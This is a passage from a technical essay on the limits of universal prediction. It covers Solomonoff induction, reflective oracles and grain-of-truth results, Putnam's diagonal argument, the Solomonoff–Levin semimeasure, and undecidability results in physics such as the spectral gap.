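A more ordinary reason to include incomputable hypotheses is that a learner may have to predict other learners. Solomonoff's predictor is incomputable, so a world whose events depend on its predictions can be incomputable too. If an opponent always chooses the bit to which the learner assigns the lower probability, the learner's log loss is at least one bit in every round. The learner's total loss on any computable sequence is finite, so the opponent's sequence is incomputable, and so is any world that contains both of them.

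Nobody can build Solomonoff's predictor, but limited versions of it face a similar difficulty. A learner that runs every program up to a certain length for a million steps each needs far more than a million steps itself, so it tries neither itself nor another learner of the same design. If two such learners negotiated, neither would include the other among its hypotheses.

Game theorists have studied this since the 1990s. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that a Bayesian player in an endlessly repeated game learns to predict the other players if her prior gives positive probability to the strategies they use. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best strategies for players who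 believe that everyone else's strategy comes from that class.

Small classes with this property are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players repeat the game, and for every round t the class contains the strategy of cooperating until round t or until someone has defected, whichever comes first, and defecting from then on. The class also contains the version that never defects first. If a player expects her opponent to use one of these strategies, her own best strategy is also in the class. After any defection she expects only defection, so she should defect too. Before that, she only has to choose when to stop cooperating, ideally just before her opponent does.

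The class of all computable strategies does not have the property. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match. Suppose the first player has a prior over all computable strategies and cares only about the current round, so she always shows the side she expects from her opponent. If her strategy were computable, an opponent could run it and show the opposite side every time. The opponent's strategy would then also be computable, so she would eventually predict it with near certainty and win. But this opponent beats her every round, so her strategy must be incomputable and lie outside the class. The class of all strategies, computable or not, is uncountable and so too large for a mixture. Nachbar, and Foster and Young, proved further impossibility results.

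### Reflective oracles

In 2015 Fallenstein and colleagues found a way round this obstacle by introducing reflective oracles. They consider programs that can toss coins and can ask an oracle about one another. A question consists of a program T, a history and a fraction p, and asks whether T, given that history, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. T may consult the same oracle while it runs. The oracle is reflective if for every T and every history there is a number q such that

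P(T outputs 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(T outputs 0),

and the oracle answers "yes" whenever p is less than q and "no" whenever p is greater than q. If p equals q, it may answer at random.

If T is certain to output 0 or 1, q must equal the probability that T outputs 1. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, q can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The choice of q divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, which turns a semimeasure into a proper measure.

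The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose T asks the oracle whether T outputs 1 with a probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" with probability one half, T outputs 1 with probability one half. This equals the threshold in the question, and the oracle may answer at random when the two are equal. Wyeth and colleagues note that every reflective oracle has to answer this question with a fair coin toss.

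Any set of answers determines what the programs do, which in turn determines which answers are correct. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point argument to prove that at least one set of answers is correct about the behavior it produces. Their proof did not show how to find one, but later work established that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Solomonoff's predictions are also limit-computable, so by that measure this oracle is no harder to compute than they are.

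In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) considers the class of all measures that programs can generate with the help of a fixed reflective oracle. This class contains a predictor that dominates every member. With an oracle that never answers at random, by contrast, any predictor that dominates the corresponding class lies outside it.

Reflection makes the opponent who picks the less likely bit almost harmless. Suppose the opponent asks the same oracle whether the predictor's probability for a 1 is greater than one half. The opponent then belongs to the class, so the predictor has bounded regret against the measure describing the opponent's behaviour. Whenever the predictor's probability is not exactly one half, the opponent's choice is fixed, and the predictor loses at least one bit more than that measure. If the measure has weight 2^-100, the expected number of such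 rounds is at most 100. In all other rounds, the predictor's probability is exactly one half, and the oracle may answer the opponent at random.

The reflective predictor also gives a guarantee that an ordinary regret bound lacks, since the ordinary bound limits only the combined loss on the digit-emitting object and its copier. Kusum reports that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane constructed a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before, but the probability that Solomonoff's best-known prior assigns to the repeated bits doesn't converge to 1. They used the prior's predictions to choose the other bits. The prior does learn deterministic rules of this kind if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

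Kusum compares the reflective predictor with a hypothesis that uses the predictor's probabilities for the original digits and assigns probability 1 to every copy. A program with access to the oracle can compute those probabilities, so the hypothesis belongs to the class. Its loss on the original digits equals the predictor's, so the regret bound applies to the copies alone. The probability that the predictor assigns to the copies converges to 1, wherever the digits come from. Kusum proves a similar result for rules that give only probabilities, a case that Lattimore and his colleagues had left open for Solomonoff's rescaled prior.

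*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) applied reflective oracles to games. Its class of environments includes some with other, equally powerful Bayesian agents. Wyeth and colleagues find that the paper neither fully stated nor fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. Their class contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. If the players know the rules of a repeated game, their play eventually comes within any chosen margin of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The same holds for players who don't know the rules, provided they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act as if it were true.

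*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to learners that predict their own actions as well as their readings. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the learner. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct a prior that covers all computable universes and satisfies the grain-of-truth condition, so these learners can predict one another consistently.

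Their learners behave differently from those of Wyeth and colleagues. A universe that contains two similar agents has a shorter program than one that contains two unrelated agents, so the prior gives similar agents more probability. A learner can then treat its own choice as evidence about a similar agent's choice. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies, it will cooperate, because its cooperation indicates that the copy will cooperate too, whereas the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational, since neither copy's choice causes the other's. Constructing the prior doesn't settle that dispute, but it lets mathematicians study such reasoning in learners with very broad hypotheses.

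All these results require every learner to use the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can divide the missing probability of the same program differently, so a learner using one oracle might not have correct hypotheses about learners using another. The theory does not explain how separate learners would come to share an oracle.

Reflective oracles are also much weaker than the box in Dai's story. Suppose a program runs program j and outputs 1 if j halts. If j halts, q must be 1, but if it doesn't, q can be anything from 0 to 1, including 1, so asking about this program need not reveal whether j halts. A learner whose class contains other learners like itself may therefore still assign the aliens' claim probability zero.

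## The view that no class of hypotheses is universal

Every prior described so far gives probability zero to some world that people can describe. Solomonoff's prior leaves out the alien box, and Dai's replacement in set theory leaves out a device that decides truth in set theory. Some philosophers think such gaps are unavoidable because every prior contains an assumption that is false in some possible worlds, such as the assumption that the data come from a computable measure.

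Sterkenburg traces this view to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who held that rationality requires coherent probabilities, updated on the evidence, but does not determine the initial probabilities, called the prior. In 2000, the philosopher Colin Howson connected this view to David Hume's argument that every inference from past to future assumes that the two are alike in some way. In a Bayesian learner, the prior contains that assumption.

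Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend Solomonoff's prior, agree that learning needs a bias and give an example. An unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and a learner has seen it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Of the 19^16 functions that fit these data, 19^15 give any particular value at 0. A learner that weights all functions equally still gives each value a probability of 1/19, as it would with no data. Most people would guess 0 because f(x) = x fits the data, but the remainder when x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) is divided by 19 fits equally well and gives 9. Past experience with other functions cannot justify the guess of 0 on its own, because predicting what kind of function comes next is another learning problem of the same form.

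Since a learner needs some bias, the best hope for a universal learner is a very broad bias. Computability is an obvious candidate, because a learner reliable for every computable source will eventually detect any pattern a program can generate.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no machine can be a universal learner. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly a body of evidence supports a prediction. Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam set two conditions for an adequate method. If the observations follow a computable pattern, the method must eventually give every correct next observation a probability above one half. The method must also be computable. Putnam proved that no method meets both conditions.

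Given any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, we run p on the bits so far and add the bit that p considers less likely, or 0 if it considers them equally likely. The sequence is computable because the program for p, with a few extra lines, generates it. But p never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step, whereas a predictor that runs the generating program has zero loss.

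This version of the proof assumes that a program can compare p's probabilities with one half, which is not always possible for computable real numbers. The program can instead calculate the probability at step t to within 2^-(t+2) and add the bit that appears less likely. That bit's true probability is then at most 1/2 + 2^-(t+2), and p's total loss after n steps is still more than n − 1 bits.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple computable predictor. After n bits, r of which were ones, it assigns a probability of (r+1)/(n+2) to the next bit being a 1.

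| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit added | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The result is the alternating sequence 010101..., which Laplace's rule never learns to predict. We could try to fix this by mixing the rule with the hypothesis that the bits alternate, giving each a weight of 1/2. The mixture gives an initial 1 a probability of 1/4, so the construction now starts with a 1, which refutes the alternating hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule. The construction goes on to produce 10010101..., which the mixture never learns to predict. Adding that sequence to the mixture would lead to another sequence that the new mixture never learns. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a predictor which confidently contradicts p takes about as long to run as p itself. Adding many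 such rivals to a mixture makes it much slower, and there will always be another rival that it cannot match.

It follows that a learner that succeeds on all computable sequences must be incomputable, as the mixture of all computable measures is. The mixture is incomputable because no program can list the computable measures, even though its weights can be as simple as 2^-i for the i-th measure. If a program could list them, we would put fair coin tossing on the list and calculate the mixture to within 2^-n by adding its first n terms, because the remaining weights add up to at most 2^-n. The mixture would then be a computable predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument rules out.

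A program only slightly longer than a predictor's own can generate the sequence that defeats it. A predictor with a short program therefore fails on a sequence that is simple by Solomonoff's standard. Such sequences are thus harder to dismiss as too complicated to matter, though a particular one may still be unlikely to occur in nature.

Carnap replied that he wanted to cover only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of those just before it. Putnam's example of a law outside this class was that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap thought no physicist would seriously consider such a law, while Putnam thought ordinary scientific methods could establish it. Carnap may have been right about physicists, but he was restricting the prior to the regularities he expected to find, and Howson says every prior is restricted in this way.

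### Adding hypotheses as scientists propose them

Putnam believed that science avoids the problem because scientists keep proposing new theories. In his version of the hypothetico-deductive method, scientists list hypotheses in the order people propose them and always use the first one that fits the data. If anyone proposes the true computable hypothesis, scientists will eventually adopt and keep it.

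The rules of this method are easy to program, but somebody has to supply the hypotheses. In 1994 Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour asked why Putnam's method should get its hypotheses from outside when Carnap's does not. No program can supply every computable hypothesis and nothing else, so the method with a complete supply is as incomputable as a universal mixture.

Sterkenburg adds that Bayesians can use an open-ended supply in the same way. Every computable hypothesis is included in some computable mixture, so a Bayesian can accommodate whatever computable hypothesis someone proposes. In this sense both methods are universal recipes for building learners, although neither produces a computable learner that is itself universal.

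### The Solomonoff–Levin semimeasure

Logicians had met a similar obstacle with functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the functions that are computable for every input, as f_1, f_2, f_3 and so on. Then g(n) = f_n(n) + 1 would also be computable for every input, yet it would differ from each f_n at n. So no program can produce such a list. But if we admit programs that may run forever on some inputs, a program can list them all. Then g causes no contradiction. If the n-th program computes g, it never halts on input n, and g(n) has no value.

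Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, applied this idea to Solomonoff's theory around 1970. For any program that reads coin tosses and writes output bits that it can't erase, let ν(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. Some programs stop producing output, so ν may be only a semimeasure. For example, suppose a program reads one toss, then prints 0s forever if the toss is 0, but prints a single 1 and nothing more if it is 1. Then ν(1) is 1/2, but ν(10) and ν(11) are both 0, so the probabilities of the two-bit strings add up to only 1/2.

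We can approximate ν(x) from below by running the program on more and more possible series of tosses and adding up the probabilities of those that have produced x so far. Every program of this type therefore defines a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and Levin showed that every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from such a program. Since nobody has to check whether the program keeps producing output, a program can list the whole class as ν_1, ν_2, ν_3 and so on. The mixture

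M(x) = Σ 2^-i ν_i(x)

is also lower semicomputable, because at stage s a program can add up its stage-s approximations to the first s terms. M therefore belongs to the class and dominates every member, including all the computable measures. It is known as a Solomonoff–Levin semimeasure.

Putnam's construction does not work directly on M because it requires finding the less likely of two bits, and a program can compute only lower bounds for M(x0) and M(x1). The bit that looks less likely now may turn out to be more likely after further computation.

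Solomonoff's best-known prior, defined by feeding coin tosses to a universal machine, is also of this type. Sterkenburg reports a theorem that the priors defined this way, using different universal machines, are exactly the mixtures of the class with computable weights. Replacing the fair coin tosses with almost any other computable source of bits gives the same set of priors. He concludes that these priors are reliable because they dominate the class, and that their preference for short programs adds nothing to this guarantee. If he is right, an appeal to simplicity cannot replace an argument for the choice of class.

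### Why the predictions are less computable than the prior

After seeing the bits x, a learner assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1. A program can approximate M(x1) and M(x) from below, but their ratio can rise or fall as the approximations improve. Suppose the lower bounds are 0.06 for M(x1) and 0.10 for M(x), which makes the ratio 0.6. If the bound on M(x) rises to 0.15 while the other stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.4. If the bounds then rise to 0.12 and 0.16, the ratio rises to 0.75. The estimates converge to M(x1)/M(x), so the prediction is limit-computable.

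Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the predictions are not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof based on the learner's success on every computable sequence. The learner's total loss on such a sequence is finite, so its probabilities for the correct bits must approach 1.

Suppose a program could approximate the learner's predictions from below. Whenever the probability of a 1 is above one half, the program would eventually confirm this. The learner must converge on every computable sequence, including the sequence of all ones. So if the program examines the predictions after one 1, two 1s, three 1s and so on in parallel, it eventually finds a number of ones after which it can confirm that another 1 has a probability above one half. It writes down that many ones and then a 0. It then searches in the same way for a further run of ones to add, followed by another 0. Repeating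 this forever produces a computable sequence with infinitely many zeros, each at a point where the learner gave a 1 a probability above one half. The learner therefore never converges on this sequence, which is a contradiction.

The proof uses no other property of M, so no lower semicomputable predictor can succeed on all computable sequences. Moving to semimeasures therefore gives the class of priors a universal member without doing the same for a natural class of predictors. This weakens the argument that M does at least as well as any possible method of prediction. M is optimal among the predictors that come from lower semicomputable semimeasures, but it is unclear why those should count as all the possible methods. If we accept limit-computable predictions because M's own predictions are limit-computable, then we should compare M with every limit-computable predictor.

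### Stronger oracles and the arithmetical hierarchy

Neither M nor any other limit-computable predictor can compete with all of them. Suppose we have a program whose estimates converge to a predictor's probabilities, and a halting oracle, which determines whether any given program halts. For any estimate, we can write a second program that searches for a later estimate more than a hundredth away and halts if it finds one. If the oracle shows that this second program never halts, the current estimate is accurate to within a hundredth. The same method works for any other accuracy, so we can carry out Putnam's construction using the oracle. The predictor never learns the resulting sequence, which is limit-computable because any sequence that a program can compute with a halting oracle is limit-computable.

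We could instead give the learner the halting oracle. A mixture's hypotheses don't have to be computable. Programs that consult an oracle are still finite texts, so the measures they compute form a countable class, and a mixture of them exists. In Ebtekar and colleagues' definition of M^q, the background information q can be any infinite string, including the answers to all halting questions. A learner with this q can come to believe the aliens' claim about their box, and its hypotheses include the coin whose bias is Chaitin's constant.

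Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a related extension in 2002, using machines that may revise the bits they have printed as long as each bit eventually settles. Ebtekar and colleagues also note that the Solomonoff–Levin choice is only one of several limit-computable predictors that dominate every computable one.

But programs that can consult a halting oracle have a halting problem of their own, which that oracle cannot solve. They cannot compute a mixture of all the measures they can compute, for the same reason that ordinary programs cannot compute the original mixture. A stronger oracle would answer halting questions about these programs, but programs that consult the stronger oracle would have their own halting problem, and so on.

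These levels form the arithmetical hierarchy, which Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski introduced in the 1940s. It classifies questions about whole numbers by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in their statement. "Program j halts" means that there is a step at which it stops. "Program j halts on every input" means that for every input there is a step at which it stops, so it belongs one level higher. "Program j halts on all inputs beyond some point" adds another "there is", for the point, and belongs one level higher still. Each level contains questions that no program can answer even with an oracle for all the levels below. Lower semicomputability corresponds to a single "there is", and the limit-computable sequences are those that a program can compute with an oracle for the first level.

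Sterkenburg argues that the two diagonal proofs, Putnam's and the one about runs of ones, apply at every level, so widening the class never yields a level that contains a universal predictor for itself. Ord, in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, points out that a diagonal argument produces a contradiction only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function. A learner with a halting oracle can therefore predict every sequence that defeats a computable learner, but it fails on some sequence that a program with the same oracle can generate.

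The class of all measures in the hierarchy does not contain its own mixture. These measures are countable, so they have a mixture. If it were at some level, the sequence that defeats it would be no more than a level or so higher. That sequence would then belong to the class, so the mixture would have to learn it, which is a contradiction. Dai's device for deciding the truth of arithmetic statements is also outside the class.

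Reflective oracles are a partial exception, since the class of measures that programs can generate with such an oracle contains a predictor that dominates every member. The class is not one of the levels, so this does not conflict with Sterkenburg's result. But the class still doesn't cover every possible source. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and for these the predictor's probabilities are limit-computable too, so a program with a halting oracle could construct a sequence that the predictor never learns.

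### The prior as a compromise

A defender can reply that the Solomonoff–Levin semimeasure is the best compromise between Putnam's conditions. It succeeds on every computable source, and its predictions, though not computable, are the limits of computable guesses. Sterkenburg answers that one could just as well call it unsatisfactory on both counts, since its class is wider than the computable measures and its predictions are not computable. If both conditions are requirements, we should conclude that no method satisfies them.

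He also argues that a forecaster who has to announce a probability by noon must at some point stop improving her approximation to the predictor. If she decides when to stop by a computable rule, her forecasts are those of a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction yields a computable sequence on which they fail. If her rule is incomputable, she is not using a mechanical method.

If we no longer require that a program can at least approximate the predictions, Sterkenburg sees no reason to prefer M to the original mixture of all computable measures. That mixture is a proper probability measure, and it is easier to understand the assumption that the data come from a computable measure than that they come from a semimeasure. The regret bound also holds for the mixture on every sequence. Putnam's argument does not refute this bound, but it shows that the predictor that satisfies it is not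 one of the computable methods it is compared with.

### The prior as an ideal

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his theory could be a "gold standard" for learning systems, even though it is incomputable. Rathmanner and Hutter agree, and say that his work has arguably solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the predictor as a formal optimum in the limit of infinite computing power. Engineers can approximate it by limiting the length of the programs they run and the number of steps each program takes, and then raising those limits.

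An ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it, but we need some way to tell which methods are closer to it. We can calculate the error of an approximation to √2, but no program can calculate how far an approximation to Solomonoff's prediction is from its limit. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to some version of the ideal. We can design a universal machine that runs only this predictor within the chosen limits on program length and running time, and runs other programs only beyond those limits. Knowing that a method is an approximation therefore tells us little unless we already have a reason to prefer a particular universal machine.

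If we fix the machine, raising the limits helps because a mixture of computable predictors has bounded regret against each predictor it includes, and higher limits let it include more. Sterkenburg thinks this amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. A learner with limited time also needs to know which hypotheses to try first, and any ordering is an assumption about which patterns are likely to occur.

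Sterkenburg makes the same point about attempts to explain neural networks' success by comparing them with Solomonoff's prior. Chris Mingard and colleagues found in 2025 that certain networks favour functions that a standard compression algorithm can describe briefly. Sterkenburg accepts that this may be an important discovery about those networks. But the finding identifies one bias, and researchers still have to find out which data that bias suits.

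Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed in 2023. Critics object that Solomonoff's prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Defenders reply that the different versions converge to the same predictions, with probability one, if the data come from a computable measure. Critics also object that the prior is incomputable, and defenders reply that people can use computable approximations. Neth argues that defenders can't rely on both replies, because the approximations need not converge with one another.

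Laplace's rule and its repaired version, which also includes the alternating hypothesis, are both computable, so each counts as an approximation for some universal machine. On the sequence 010101..., the repaired version's probability for the correct next bit approaches one, while that of Laplace's rule stays close to one half. More data from this computable source will never make their predictions converge. We could require all acceptable approximations to assign probability zero to the same sets of sequences, not just the same individual sequences. Their predictions would then converge with probability one whenever one of them describes the source correctly. But by Putnam's argument, they would also all rule out some computable sequence, so the requirement would add an assumption beyond computability.

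A defender might answer that the learner should keep refining its approximation, for example by doubling the number of programs it considers after every thousand readings, so that it eventually considers every program. But if a computable rule determines when the learner adds programs and how long it runs them, the whole procedure is a single computable predictor. Putnam's construction then yields a computable sequence on which the predictor's total advantage over a fair coin always stays below one bit.

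## Whether undecidable questions in physics show that its laws are incomputable

No learner can succeed on every possible source of data, so it matters which sources physics gives us reason to expect. Since 1990, physicists and mathematicians have proved that many questions about particles, fluids and quantum materials are undecidable, and some writers have concluded that the laws of nature must be incomputable. These results concern sense (c), in which there is some question about a model's long-run behaviour that no program can answer in every case. A Turing machine made of gears already has this property. The newer results extend it to systems that look nothing like computers: a single particle, a steadily flowing liquid and a sheet of interacting atoms.

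### A particle that imitates a Turing machine

Moore (1990) showed in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* that a particle moving through a three-dimensional force field can be equivalent to a Turing machine. In his theory of generalised shifts, the position of a point in a square encodes the machine's whole tape, as Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) explain in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*.

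Suppose the tape holds 0s and 1s, and a mark shows where the machine is working. We read the symbols to the right of the mark as the base-3 digits of a number y, writing 2 for each 1. The symbols to the left, read outwards from the mark, give a number x in the same way. If the tape has a single 1 on the left, next to the mark, and 1, 0, 1 on the right, then x = 2/3 and y = 2/3 + 2/27 = 20/27. Moving the mark one place to the right transfers a 1 from the right side to the left, which changes y to 3y − 2 = 2/9 and x to x/3 + 2/3 = 8/9. Moving the mark therefore stretches distances threefold in one direction and shrinks them threefold in the other.

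Each step of a Turing machine depends only on its internal state and the symbol it is reading. If we write the state on the tape next to the mark, each step depends only on a few symbols on either side of the mark. These symbols are the leading digits of x and y, so they determine which of finitely many small rectangles contains the point. Changing the symbols moves the rectangle, and moving the mark stretches it. A finite table of rectangles and their destinations therefore describes the whole machine. Wolpert and Korbel compare systems of this kind to a Turing machine with its head removed, because all that remains is a string that changes by a fixed rule.

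The particle's motion follows the table if the particle crosses the same square repeatedly and the forces carry it from each crossing point to the next one in the table. Certain rectangles contain the points at which the machine has halted, so the particle enters one of them if and only if the machine halts. For a universal machine, therefore, no program can tell, for every starting point, whether the particle will ever enter one of these rectangles.

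Moore concluded that virtually any question about the long-term motion of such a system is undecidable, even for someone who knows the starting point exactly. This differs from ordinary chaos, in which a forecaster can always extend the forecast by measuring the start more accurately. Moore's particle is chaotic too, since someone who knows y to k base-3 digits can follow the mark only about k places to the right.

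The starting point must not already contain the answer. Cardona and colleagues warn that a system that merely shifts its digits can seem to perform any computation if its starting digits record a machine's entire run, with a 0 for each step before it halts and a 1 for each step after. In Moore's system, the starting point contains only the machine's input, and for an ordinary input both coordinates are fractions.

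As with the gears, a program can calculate where the particle will be at its nth crossing by applying the table n times. It can also confirm that the particle has entered the halting region, but it cannot, in general, confirm that the particle never will.

### Ideal fluids

Moore also asked whether a flowing liquid could compute. Cardona and colleagues answered by constructing a steady flow that obeys Euler's equations, which describe a fluid that has no viscosity and cannot be compressed. They start with a reversible universal machine, in which no two configurations lead to the same next one, so the destinations of the rectangles do not overlap. They fill the gaps between the rectangles to obtain a smooth, area-preserving map of a disc. They then construct a flow that passes through the disc repeatedly and carries each point to where the map sends it. Finally, they give the surrounding space,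 a three-dimensional sphere, a geometry that makes the flow satisfy Euler's equations. A drop released at the right point then enters a certain region if and only if the machine halts. In *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror*, Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2021) call the paths of such drops undecidable.

The choice of geometry is the least physical step, because distances inside a doughnut-shaped region have to be chosen to fit the flow. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) describes another construction that works in ordinary Euclidean space. In *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021), Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas study flows that change over time, but the space they construct may have as many as 10^35 dimensions.

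In a steady flow, the velocity at any fixed place never changes, so a flow meter mounted in this fluid would always show the same reading, and a learner would soon predict it almost perfectly. The undecidable question arises only when someone follows a marked drop of the fluid.

It also depends on the fluid having no viscosity. Cardona and colleagues show that if the fluid has viscosity ν and the flow starts at M times its original speed, the speed falls in proportion to e^(−νt). A drop therefore never travels farther than it would in the ideal fluid, at the original speed, in time M/ν. With M = 1 and ν = 0.01, that is 100 units of time. The drop imitates only finitely many steps of the machine, and a program can run through all of them. They leave open whether a viscous flow that starts with finite energy could imitate a universal machine.

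### The spectral gap of an infinite lattice

The spectral gap of a quantum system is the difference between the energy of its ground state, which is the lowest possible, and the next lowest energy. Materials with a gap behave very differently at low temperatures from those without one, and some famous open problems in physics are about whether a particular model has a gap.

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) studies a square lattice of L × L particles with d possible states each. Only neighbours interact, and the interactions are the same everywhere, so at most three finite matrices specify the model. The energies of the L × L lattice are the eigenvalues of a matrix with d^(L²) rows, or 512 rows when d = 2 and L = 3. A program can compute these eigenvalues to any accuracy, so the spectral gap of every finite lattice is computable.

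The theorem is about the limit as L grows. A model is gapped if it has a unique ground state and its gap stays above some fixed positive number for all large L. It is gapless if, in the limit, the possible energies form a continuous range starting at the ground state's energy. For each whole number n, Cubitt and colleagues construct a model that has a gap of at least 1 if a universal Turing machine halts on input n, and is gapless if the machine never halts. Therefore, no program can tell for every model whether it is gapped or gapless.

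A ground state does not change over time, but it can contain a computation through Richard Feynman's idea of a superposition of all the steps, each paired with a clock reading. The interactions add energy whenever a step does not follow correctly from the one before, so the state with the lowest energy is the history of a correct computation. The input n is encoded in the binary digits of an angle in the interactions. The computation runs a quantum algorithm to read these digits, then runs the universal machine on them. A further interaction adds energy if the machine halts.

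The energy that a single history gains from halting shrinks towards zero as the lattice grows, so Cubitt and colleagues add a layer of tiles, discovered by Raphael Robinson, that fit together only in a pattern that never repeats. The pattern contains squares of increasing size, each size four times the last, and a copy of the computation runs along one edge of each square. If the machine halts, every large enough square adds a small amount of energy. The number of such squares grows with the area of the lattice, so the total energy grows without limit. If the machine never halts, a small correction to the interactions keeps the total below zero.

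The last step turns this difference in energy into a gap. Cubitt and colleagues combine the computing layers with a layer known to be gapless, and give each particle one additional state. When every particle is in its additional state, the total energy is zero. If the machine halts, the energy of the computing layers rises far above zero, so this zero-energy state is the lowest, with a gap of at least 1 above it. If the machine never halts, the computing layers have the lowest energy, and the gapless layer adds a continuous range of energies just above it.

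If the machine halts only after an enormous number of steps, lattices too small to hold the computation look gapless, and a gap of 1 appears at some threshold size. No program can compute an upper limit on this size from n, because such a program could decide whether the machine halts by examining one finite lattice. Specker's number is incomputable for the same reason. Physicists usually estimate the properties of an infinite lattice from finite ones, and the theorem rules out any general method for telling when a finite lattice is large enough.

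Cubitt and colleagues admit that their models are highly artificial, that d is very large, and that they don't know whether the result survives small changes to the interactions. *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) extends the undecidability result to models with more symmetry.

Undecidability always concerns a family of models. For any single model, either a program that just prints "gapped" or one that just prints "gapless" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. Cubitt and colleagues also prove that, for any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, there are individual models for which the axioms neither prove nor refute the existence of a gap. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) relies on the same distinction between what a program can answer and what axioms can prove.

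### Chains, and the gap in the bulk

In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018), Bausch and colleagues found a similar result for chains of particles. Like the result for square lattices, it concerns finite systems with particular conditions at their edges. Such systems can be misleading, because disturbances at the ends of a chain can have very low energies even when the interior has a gap.

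*The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) defines the spectral gap of an infinite chain with no ends as the least energy needed to disturb its ground state locally. If the chain has several ground states, the paper uses the one with the largest gap.

Their algorithm produces upper bounds that come arbitrarily close to this bulk gap. For a finite stretch of the chain, it checks whether any consistent set of average measurement results is compatible with a gap of a given size. If none is, the infinite chain cannot have a gap of that size. Longer stretches and more varied disturbances give tighter bounds.

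No algorithm can produce lower bounds that do the same. To prove this, Xu and colleagues construct a chain for each input m. The chain has a gap of at least 4 if a universal machine never halts on m, and no gap if it halts. Each particle is either in state A or in one of several states of type B, and every boundary between A and B adds 2 units of energy. If every particle starts in state A, changing a stretch to type B creates two boundaries, which add 4 units. If the machine never halts, the interactions within the stretch cannot lower the energy, so every disturbance adds at least 4. If the machine halts, the interactions within a long enough stretch can contribute less than −4, so the total energy falls below that of the all-A state, which is then no longer a ground state. The B particles also have a second interaction that allows a continuous range of energies, so the gap disappears.

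If the machine halts, the algorithm's upper bounds eventually fall below 4, which shows that this chain has no gap. If the machine never halts, the bounds stay at 4 or above, but no finite calculation can show this in every such case. By contrast, a program can approximate Chaitin's constant from below but not from above.

The upper bounds also apply to models that physicists study for other reasons, such as the kagome antiferromagnet, a model of magnetic atoms at the corners of a pattern of triangles. Early large simulations suggested that this model had a gap, and later ones suggested that it did not. Xu and colleagues prove that its bulk gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction, but this does not settle whether the gap is zero.

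### What a learner has to predict

Undecidability results limit which questions anyone can answer by a general method. The physicist David Wolpert told Quanta Magazine (2025) that they "place major limitations on what we humans can come up with". But a learner of Solomonoff's type only has to predict the next reading.

Suppose each reading of Moore's particle records whether the particle is in the halting region at its next crossing. A program that applies the table generates the whole sequence of readings. For the lattice, an experimenter could make samples with L = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and record whether each has a gap of at least 1/2. A program that calculates the eigenvalues generates these readings, including the change at the threshold size. The program can always compare the gap with 1/2 because the matrix entries are algebraic numbers. In both cases the universal mixture includes the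 true hypothesis.

The learner can still be badly wrong about the infinite lattice. Suppose two programs fit all the samples so far. One calculates the gap from the true law and has weight 2^-100, while the other always prints "no gap" beyond the first few samples and has weight 2^-20. They make the same predictions until the threshold, so the data cannot favour either. If a gap appears there, the learner will have given it a probability of only about 2^-80, so its log loss on that one reading is about 80 bits. After that it relies on the true law. If no gap ever appears, the two programs keep making the same predictions for ever.

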